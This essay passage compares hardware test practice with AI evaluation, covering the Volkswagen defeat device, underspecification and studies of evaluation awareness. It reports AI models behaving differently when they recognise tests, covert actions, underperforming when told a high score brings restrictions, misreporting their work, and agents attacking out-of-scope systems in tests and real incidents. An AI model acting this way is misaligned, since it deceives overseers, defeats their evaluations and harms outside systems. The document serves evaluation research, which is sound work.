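No laboratory could reproduce the rocket's large accelerations, but the board found that engineers could have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable rotated it, and that this test would have exposed the fault. They could also have included almost the entire unit in the system tests. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure. Hindsight matters less here than usual, because the unit would have switched itself off during the test and engineers would have noticed without knowing what to look for.

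Furniss quotes John Creland, who managed the satellite project, as saying more bluntly that management had refused to approve a system test when it decided to use the Ariane 4 equipment. Creland had just lost his satellites and was not neutral, but his account is compatible with the board's, since managers can refuse a test for reasons that engineers consider valid.

NASA's Goddard standard allows engineers to treat reused hardware as qualified if it is sufficiently similar and its earlier tests cover the new mission's environments. The rule is sensible, but it would have exposed the Ariane fault only if the reviewers had counted the trajectory as part of the environment.

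In its *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), ESA promised to test with real equipment wherever possible, simulate real trajectories, and deliberately overlap successive tests. Before the accident, each level of testing was meant to check only what the previous level could not. Overlap makes it less likely that something goes untested because engineers wrongly believed an earlier test had covered it.

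### Objections to full realism

The missing Ariane test would have been cheap compared with the rocket, but many realistic tests cost far more. A satellite maker can't reproduce every orbit in a vacuum chamber, so engineers hold the satellite in a few steady conditions, compare its temperatures with a computer model's predictions, correct the model, and use it to predict temperatures in the other orbits. Welch recommends at least three such conditions: operating hot, operating cold, and cold with the equipment switched off. This saves a lot of testing, but after three decades of such comparisons engineers still need the 11 °C allowance. A model also can't predict the effects of a process its makers left out.

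Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Goddard requires a hazard analysis for each environmental test and prefers to remove the hazard or substitute something harmless. Either remedy may also remove the cause of the failure. For example, water can replace a toxic propellant in a leak test, but it won't swell a Teflon seal as nitrogen tetroxide does. If hardware enters service in stages, engineers can use the real fluid in real conditions while few people are exposed, as NASA plans to do by flying cargo on the next Starliner. However, the early missions may not include the rare combination of conditions that causes a failure.

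Some tests destroy the hardware. A pyrotechnic device, such as an explosive bolt, works only once, so engineers can't test the one that will fly. They fire others of the same design instead, and the results apply to the flight device only as far as the devices are alike. This evidence also accumulates slowly. Even 59 firings without a failure support a claim of only 95% reliability, at 95% confidence.

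Another objection is that realistic conditions are hard to repeat. Military trials in the Arctic, deserts and the tropics have found critical faults that laboratory tests missed, but engineers can't recreate the same sandstorm for a second test. Welch warns that even in a laboratory, a unit tested before its inner parts reach a steady temperature may fail in ways that are unrealistic and nearly impossible to duplicate. The Space Force standard therefore requires engineers to wait for a steady temperature before running functional tests, although they still monitor the unit while its temperature changes.

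To limit the number of tests, engineers often test only the extremes and assume a part that works at both ends of a range also works in between. This assumption is usually reasonable for strength or thermal expansion. It would have failed for the ice on British Airways Flight 38, which stuck at intermediate temperatures but hardly at all in the coldest fuel.

A test that is too severe can also lead to needless redesign. In flight, a part's mounting moves with it, which limits the force between them. A vibration table hardly yields, so at the part's resonances the force can be far greater than in flight. A bracket that would have survived the mission may break, and engineers may then add weight to fix a problem that occurs only in the test. NASA's vibration standard allows them to cap the force at the level predicted for flight. But if the prediction is too low, the test will be too gentle,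 so engineers need good data on service conditions to reduce the severity safely.

In-service monitoring can supply those data and show whether the other assumptions were right. It works best for gradual changes, such as rising friction in a valve, because operators have time to act. It could not have saved the first Ariane 5, which broke up less than three seconds after its backup unit shut down.

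## How does learned behaviour differ from hardware failure under test?

Engineers can list many of the ways a valve might fail because they designed it and know what each part does. Nobody designs an AI model's behaviour this way. The model is a program containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer works through examples and adjusts the weights until the program's outputs score well. An image classifier learns from labelled photographs. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns first from a vast amount of text and then from examples and ratings of good answers. Developers choose the examples and the scoring, but they don't write the rules the trained model follows, and they usually can't work out those rules by inspecting the weights.

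Before release, developers evaluate the model on examples they kept out of training. For an image classifier, these are usually photographs drawn at random from the same collection as the training photographs. For a language model, they may be exam questions, programming tasks, harmful requests it should refuse, or longer jobs in a simulated workplace. An evaluation is closest to a qualification test. Developers have little need for an acceptance test, since every copy of the model has the same weights.

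| | Physical component | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off a failure | Physical conditions, such as heat or pressure | Anything in the input, including wording and signs of a test |
| Nearby conditions | Usually give similar results | May give very different results |
| Copies | Vary with manufacture | Share every fault, but a retrained model may have different ones |
| Wear | Changes the part with use | None, though updates change the model |
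| Repeating a test | May damage the part | Leaves the weights unchanged and shows how much the answers vary |
| Correcting a failure found in a test | Engineers change the part | Further training may correct the fault everywhere or only in cases like those tested |

For a valve, tests at both ends of a temperature range usually cover the temperatures in between. Engineers have no comparable scale for requests to a language model, so they can't assume that a request is safe because it seems to fall between two that they tested. Shared faults also limit the value of redundancy, since a copy of a model that checks another's work may make the same mistake.

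A language model doesn't wear out, but its input grows during a long session to include all the earlier messages and results, much as heat builds up in hardware. If this makes the model go wrong, it may work normally again in a new session. A short test in a new session would miss the fault, just as short firings of Starliner's thrusters missed the fault there after the thrusters had cooled.

### Signs of a test are part of the input

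A seal responds to heat whether or not anyone is testing it. A model's output depends on its input, and the input may contain signs of a test:

swelling of a seal = f(temperature, time, propellant)

output of a model = g(task, signs of a test, everything else in the input)

The model would also respond the same way to a test input and an identical real one, apart from any random variation in its answers. But test inputs often contain made-up company names, unusually tidy files or a question with one clear answer. Unlike a seal, a model can be affected by these details if training has produced a rule that uses them.

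Engineers have to reproduce a few physical conditions for a seal test to represent service. To be sure that a test of an AI model does so, they would also have to remove every detail that distinguishes the test from real use, including details they haven't noticed.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an intermediate case, because the engine was physical but software controlled how it ran. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved cars based on laboratory tests on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car follows a published sequence of speeds. In a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its staff realised they could not design a diesel that would both meet the 2007 limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and sell well. Instead, they wrote software to detect the test, which US law calls a defeat device.

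In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the rule by analysing the software from the cars' engine computers. When the engine started, the software selected test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within broad limits, which most ordinary trips also met. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. One version contained seven pairs of curves marking the time and distance profiles of known emissions tests. Once the car left all seven profiles, the software switched to normal driving mode, in which it could change the fuel injection and how much exhaust the engine recirculated. Recirculation lowers NOx but produces more soot, which adds to the load on the particulate filter, so Volkswagen had a reason to reduce recirculation on the road.

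The software started in test mode, which made errors less likely to expose the device, because a car that mistook a road trip for a test only ran more cleanly. But in about 2012 some cars developed hardware faults, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode on the road. In response, they changed the software to start in road mode and switch when it detected a test. They also had it check the angle of the steering wheel, since drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. These changes made the detection more precise but left the high emissions as they were.

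Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) revealed the gap in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* by measuring three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, on the road with portable equipment.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | About half the standard | 15 to 35 times the standard |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | Just over a third of the standard | 5 to 20 times the standard |
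| Third car, with urea injection | No result reported | At or below the standard, except about 10 times it on the hilly route |

The Volkswagen with the NOx trap emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with a warm engine, which normally lowers NOx, so a cold start can't explain the difference. The EPA later reported NOx emissions of up to 40 times the standard in about 590,000 vehicles (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

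These measurements showed that the laboratory test did not predict emissions on the road, but they did not show why. The third car also exceeded the standard in the hills, and the Volkswagen with urea injection met it on flat stretches of motorway. Both results could have come from an engine that simply performed poorly under heavy loads. Volkswagen's employees gave regulators false explanations of this kind, such as differences in driving patterns, until one of them disobeyed instructions in August 2015 and revealed that some of the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer.

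Large gaps were also common in Europe. After the scandal, European governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, according to an article from the University of Michigan. About 90% exceeded a limit they had met in the laboratory, by more than six times on average. The manufacturers claimed legal exemptions, some of which exist for good reasons.

Contag and colleagues say that regulators who treat the car as a black box have almost no chance of discovering such software during a standard test. Changing the test works better. In September 2015 the EPA began using procedures designed to detect defeat devices, and the agency said in an announcement reposted by ScienceBlog that these led directly to the discovery of violations in Volkswagen's larger diesel engines.

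### Rules that nobody wrote

Volkswagen's engineers chose the cues and wrote the rule, but training can make a model depend on a cue in a similar way without anyone intending it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so the marks helped the model predict the labels in its data. In use, the model would see lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

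In that example the cue improved the score, so training favoured it. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in rules that score equally well. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the same design and training data. Which model it produces then depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the weights' starting values, among other things.

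Fifty copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for the random seed, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so most models scored between about 15% and 25%. A model's rank on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones. A larger classifier, trained on far more data, was more accurate on the altered images, but its copies also varied more on them than on ordinary photographs.

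The effect was smaller on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was about twice that on ordinary photographs for the smaller classifier and five times for the larger one. The differences were still greater than random errors would explain.

The problem also appeared in ten models for detecting eye disease, which differed only in the starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the familiar cameras, but not for the new one.

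These results suggest a way to separate two kinds of fault. If identically trained models all fail in the same way in use, the training data or the task probably favours the wrong rule, as with the ink marks. If only some fail, the training left the choice of rule open. Hardware engineers similarly distinguish a design fault from a fault in one batch. An evaluation of one trained model may not apply to a retrained one, even if the developers changed only the seed.

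Later work on language models gives a more mixed picture. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assigned to each next word. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

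This is some evidence that scale reduces the problem. But the largest models in *PolyPythias* had 410 million weights, far fewer than today's leading systems. A developer who spends months training one model also can't practically train 50 copies of it.

Models with similar average scores can also differ in ways that matter in use. Two models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly may get the same 100 wrong, or they may share no errors and differ on 200 questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) criticises earlier studies for comparing only overall scores, and examines how the random seed affects language models' answers to individual test items.

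Developers may need only a few models to estimate the disagreement. In experiments on employment data and similar tasks, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of equally good models could give nearly the same estimate as a set of about two million, provided it was diverse enough. For neural networks, though, finding every equally good model is usually impractical. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can study only the models their training procedures produce.

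Another approach is to look for the competing rules. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) trains one network to produce several sets of predictions that all fit the training data but disagree on unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use it. Developers can then look for the set that relies on the right features. The method needs examples from that setting, so it cannot replace knowledge of service conditions.

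Underspecification also explains how a model could come to depend on signs of a test. If every training and evaluation example looked slightly artificial, a model that always protects customers' passwords would get the same score as one that protects them only when the input looks artificial. Developers couldn't tell from the score which one they had. D'Amour and colleagues did not study this case or how often it happens. Researchers have since measured evaluation awareness in language models, meaning a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to assume, that it is being tested.

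### Three causes of a mismatch

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds, and the model breaks the shop's refund limit in 1% of evaluation cases and 10% of real ones. The difference has three possible causes, which call for different remedies.

Under ordinary distribution shift, real inputs differ from those in the evaluation in ways that change the task. For example, an evaluation might use short messages about one order, while real customers write long messages about several. This resembles most of the hardware cases, such as testing Starliner's thrusters without the heat from nearby hardware.

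Developers fit a model to the test when they improve its evaluation score more than they improve its work. They may train it on the test cases, or try many versions and keep the one with the best score. Hardware makers can do this too. A car maker could tune an engine to run cleanest at the speeds used in a published test, without any software to detect the test.

The model may also recognise the test. If the evaluation uses obviously fictional names and order numbers, the model may keep to the limit only when it sees them. A purely physical part cannot recognise a test, but a product with software may, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them.

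Testers can distinguish the causes by changing one thing at a time. D'Amour and colleagues describe a version of this called contrastive evaluation, which compares a model's outputs on matched inputs that differ in a chosen feature. If only one cause were at work, the refund model would break the limit at these rates:

| Test | Distribution shift | Fitting to the test | Recognition of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
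| New cases of the same kind, with signs of a test | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| The original cases, without signs of a test | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Real customers' messages, with signs of a test added | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Real results will rarely be this clear, because the causes can occur together. Removing the fictional names may also make a case harder, and testers may overlook another sign and leave it in. A hundred cases of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 10%, but reliably distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% would take more than 20,000 of each.

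Further training can make the causes harder to separate. Suppose developers find 200 cases in which the model breaks the limit, train it on 150 of them, and hold back the other 50. Testing on those 50 shows whether the correction extends to similar cases. But all 200 came from the same evaluation, so the model may have learned to keep to the limit only when the input resembles that evaluation. To check for this, developers need cases from a different source, preferably real use.

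### Where hardware practice helps and where it misleads

Much of the hardware engineers' planning carries over to AI systems. Developers can write down the conditions of use and test them in combination, such as a long session with a confusing document and an impatient user. They can test the model with the instructions and software tools it will have in service, and test again when any of these change. The zero-failure rule also applies if, as with hardware, the test cases are a representative sample of real use.

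Models are easier to test than hardware in some ways. Starliner's failed valves burned up with the service module, but developers can keep an exact copy of a model and the input on which it failed, then rerun the model on that input as often as they like without damaging it. If a fault appears in 1% of runs on one input, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

Testing with a margin is less reliable for learned behaviour than for hardware. A pump that survives petrol at 75 °C can normally survive it at 60 °C, so passing the harsher test is evidence about milder service. But a model that refuses to help with an extreme, contrived crime may still help with an ordinary fraud. The extreme case may also be easier for the model to recognise as a test, so making a test harsher could make it less representative of service.

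Standard tests have another disadvantage for models. Engineers publish hardware test procedures so that any laboratory can repeat them, and publication doesn't affect how a seal performs. But once an AI evaluation is public, its questions can end up in a later model's training data. Developers therefore need some private or newly written tests, even though outsiders will find the results harder to check.

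### Evidence that a model is hiding something

A model can do well in tests and badly in use because of distribution shift or fitting to the test, so the gap alone does not show that the model was hiding its real behaviour. Even if the behaviour changes when only the signs of a test are changed, the cause may be a simple association. For example, a model may answer exam-like questions more carefully because the exam answers in its training data were careful.

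A car can behave differently under test for an ordinary engineering reason. From 1991 to 1995, according to Contag and colleagues, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use more fuel whenever the air conditioning was on. This addressed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Emissions tests at the time took place with the air conditioning off, so they missed the excess. General Motors was fined and had to recall the cars, but the measurements alone could not show whether its engineers wanted to evade the test, stop the stalling, or both.

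Direct evidence shows that people at Volkswagen were knowingly hiding something, using software that followed the rule they had given it. In 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that a related piece of Audi software was pure "cycle-beating". Later that year a supervisor who approved the device told staff, in substance, not to get caught. Employees later destroyed documents.

Investigators can't look for emails of this kind from a model, so better evidence would be behaviour that changes to suit the consequences of each test. For example, a model might score badly in chemistry when its instructions say that a high chemistry score will lead to restrictions, and badly in arithmetic when they say the same about arithmetic. General carefulness around tests would not explain that pattern. The model's written reasoning may also help, but it does not always accurately describe what produced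 the answer.

A model may answer more carefully under test because it associates careful answers with the look of an exam, or because it responds to the consequences of being tested. Either way, the evaluation has failed to predict the model's behaviour in use, and users who relied on it are no safer if the cause was innocent. The cause matters more for the remedy, because more realistic tests may solve the first problem, but a model that responds to consequences may adapt to the new tests too.

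## Do AI evaluations predict behaviour in deployment?

Evaluations before release often correctly predict which of two AI models will behave better in deployment, but they are much less reliable at predicting how often either model will misbehave. One reason is that models can often distinguish an evaluation from real work, and some behave differently when they recognise an evaluation.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness in two main ways. They check whether a model mentions a test in its written reasoning (stated awareness), and they question the model or examine its internal workings to find out whether it can tell a test from real use (detected awareness). A model could be highly aware by both measures and still behave the same way in tests and in real use. To show that recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers have to alter that recognition and check whether the behaviour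 changes.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether AI models can tell when they are being tested in 2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the researchers gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half were evaluations and half were real use, and each half contained both chats and agentic tasks, in which a model uses software tools to do a job over many steps. Each model judged whether each transcript was an evaluation, using five differently worded prompts, and two people judged them too.

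The researchers scored the judgements on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means the judge has an 80% chance of rating a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, scoring 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks. People scored 0.996 on agentic tasks and 0.81 on chats, where the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. The models used formatting and artificial web pages as cues, and the strongest sometimes named the exact benchmark. They also mistook too many real conversations for tests.

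*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 mostly new transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, down from 0.83 in the earlier study. The choice of transcripts and questions can therefore change a score by more than the 0.05 gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models.

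Li and colleagues traced some of this variation. Every judge rated real conversations with answers written by Anthropic's Claude as less test-like than those with answers from other models, mainly because of Claude's style. Questions that worked well for one judge could work poorly for another, and using the same set for all judges lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The researchers treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

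The gap was wider when OpenAI researchers compared the company's real traffic with evaluations like those it runs before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used separate copies of GPT-5.2 to check the model's transcripts for three signs of awareness.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
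| Judge classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model reasons about how it is graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |
| Model states that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) |

Alignment means behaving as the developers intend. The judge mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. Some of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because people use chatbots for schoolwork or to see what the chatbots can do.

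As an invented worst case, suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises tests as well as the judge did, it will misbehave in at most 0.11% of test conversations but about 9.5% of real ones, so the evaluation would understate the rate by a factor of nearly 90. The judge, however, had the whole transcript and a direct question to answer, and a model doing a task starts with neither.

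### What models write about being tested

Models have become more likely to say they are being tested, both during training and from one generation to the next. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of hidden goals). Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which show the rate of such statements rising from 20% to 80% during training.

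In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes one experimental run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The model's stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning about grading and oversight emerged from training aimed only at making the model more capable, so this effect can appear even when developers don't train a model on safety tests.

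The trend continued in 2026. Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast, a trade publication. OpenAI acknowledges more signs of awareness in the later GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra in the newer model's system card (its published test report), as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of growth.

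If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, where the model, Beam, mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in ordinary use. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

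Models' written reasoning may also become less informative. The Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI asked models to alter their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control over its reasoning could omit any mention of a test.

### Does recognition change what models do?

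In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo published an experiment on covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or secretly breaking rules. They trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written specification that forbids such actions. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

But the training also made the models more likely to write that they were probably in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the researchers then edited the models' reasoning. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about tests and decreased when they added such remarks. So recognising a test affected the models' behaviour, and part of the improvement from training may not carry over to real use.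 Editing the text could not show how much effect recognition has when the models don't write it down.

Researchers can also search a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, for signs that it recognises a test. They find a pattern that differs between tests and real use, then strengthen or suppress it while the model works. Li and colleagues cite several groups that changed safety-relevant behaviour this way, including Anthropic in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This is more direct evidence of a causal effect than a count of the model's remarks about being tested, because the task stays the same and only the model's internal state changes.

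Suppressing a pattern may also make the model worse at its task, and a confused model may misbehave for that reason alone. In a forum discussion that Ivanov started, one objection was that nobody can run this experiment on the most capable models without degrading them. The reply was that a mild intervention might do little enough damage for the result to be usable. Another objection was that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment evaluations with the pattern suppressed, so the experiments cover only some of the behaviour it tests.

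Anthropic also examines activations without altering them. For each transcript in its automated behavioural audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looks for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that this recognition appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

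In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't use the 43% to correct the test results. Recognition might have affected only minor choices in those transcripts, or it might explain most of the good behaviour.

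AI models can behave worse under test than in use, although people usually worry about the opposite. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming sessions. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

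The researchers' explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. Overall, the models respected the warning in 46.1% of attempts. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The difference doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, since a confusing case could cause both the wrong guess and the failure. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could only approximately match test cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

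The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published that December, reports that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore have used the test to choose between two models and still have been badly wrong about how often either would ignore a warning.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

The most direct way to check an evaluation is to write down how often it predicts a behaviour will occur, release the model and measure the actual rate. Williams and colleagues did this for models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

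Researchers picked user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader model counted how often these answers contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations. Since users had written the messages for their own purposes, the sample reflected the operational profile much better than invented test cases do.

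When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where the two methods could be compared, the simulation was right 92% of the time and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right 54% of the time. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

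Predicted and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model, so even a crude forecast would put them in roughly the right order. A better comparison is with a forecast that rates will not change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories, and by the researchers' planned statistical measure it was no more accurate overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

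The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the test set-up. This turned out to be the main source of error. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been only about 2.5-fold. The old conversations were a good enough sample of what users would ask, but the software around the model did not match the real product. Starliner's engineers had a similar problem when they repeated the flight's pulses on a test stand that did not reproduce the flight's heat.

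The predictions for GPT-5.4 were also not fully independent. The researchers finalised them before looking at the real rates, but used a method they had updated after the model's release. The predictions for earlier models were entirely retrospective. Even so, few developers have published a comparison that could show their own tests were wrong by a factor of 21.

Simulating a conversation is much easier than simulating an agent at work, which may read files, run programs and send messages hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model comparing a real ending with a simulated one mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session,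 a copy of the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

Signs of awareness in the simulated conversations were also within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use on all three measures in the table. Agentic simulations may not match real use as closely. OpenAI has since acknowledged that inconsistent tool responses can reveal the simulation even when the task is real.

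Outside auditors without access to a company's records could use a weaker version of the method to get a rough idea of a model's behaviour, at least for chat. The researchers had their models answer 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time.

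### What simulated attacks can predict

Some evaluations create situations that almost never occur in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked targets outside the tasks' scope. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI told it that anything not listed was out of scope.

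The 29.2% attack rate applies to tasks like those in the test, not to all of Astra's real jobs. If one real job in 10,000 resembled them (an invented figure), and Astra behaved the same way, it would complete an attack in about 3 of every 100,000 jobs. The rate also depends on the instructions, so a company with vague instructions should expect a different result from one that lists every permitted target. The comparison between models is more robust, because each faced the same kind of situation.

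A model may behave worse in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no consequences, which would make the result less alarming. Real incidents in 2026 show that this isn't a safe assumption. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists several other outside systems that OpenAI's agents had broken into, including Australia's public health insurance system.

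These incidents show that models can cause real harm outside a simulation. Estimating how often this happens would also require the number of comparable runs in which no incident occurred. The incidents also affected how developers judged their earlier evidence. After incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

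Incidents have also made it harder to justify realistic tests that use the live internet. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. This protects outsiders, but training then shows less about how a model would behave on the real internet.

### The release that tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its results in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and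 on how it reported its work to users.

Nobody can check this prediction, because the model never reached the public. GPT-6.1 Astra might have behaved better in real use, as the six models did with warnings. But similar failures had already caused trouble outside tests, and a false alarm would have caused only a delay. OpenAI kept the underlying base model for later versions and said it would look for the cause of the failures.

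The decision also shows that tests can be useful despite evaluation awareness. A model that always behaved well when it recognised a test could have failed these so clearly only if it hadn't recognised them. A pass is harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. According to the passages of its system card that thezvi quotes, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This sounds like a milder version of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

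### Could simpler explanations account for the results?

Sceptics argue that researchers read too much into such behaviour and use weak controls. One of OpenAI's own cases supports them. A user had told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent also switched off security alerts, and OpenAI reports that it took the instruction to cover them. Someone who didn't know about the instruction could read this as an attempt to escape supervision. AISI's figures fell when the scope was spelled out, which also suggests that some of the attacks came from unclear instructions.

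The word "awareness" also suggests more than the experiments show. A model that sorts transcripts correctly when asked may be recognising a style of writing, as a spam filter does. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness is better understood as several partly related phenomena than as a single property that a model has or lacks. On this view, a high score on Li's transcripts is not evidence that a model adjusts its behaviour in safety tests.

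These criticisms apply most strongly to claims about a model's intentions. They matter less for prediction, because editing reasoning or suppressing activations in the experiments changed behaviour, however the model's state is best described. Misunderstanding also does not fully explain AISI's results, since Astra often recognised the scope in its reasoning and went beyond it anyway.

Better experimental controls would settle more of the disagreement than better terminology. For example, testers could give a model the same task with clear and unclear instructions, each with and without signs of a test. If clear instructions removed the misbehaviour in both settings, the sceptics' explanation would be convincing. If the misbehaviour remained only when the signs of a test were absent, the model's recognition of the test would be the likelier explanation.

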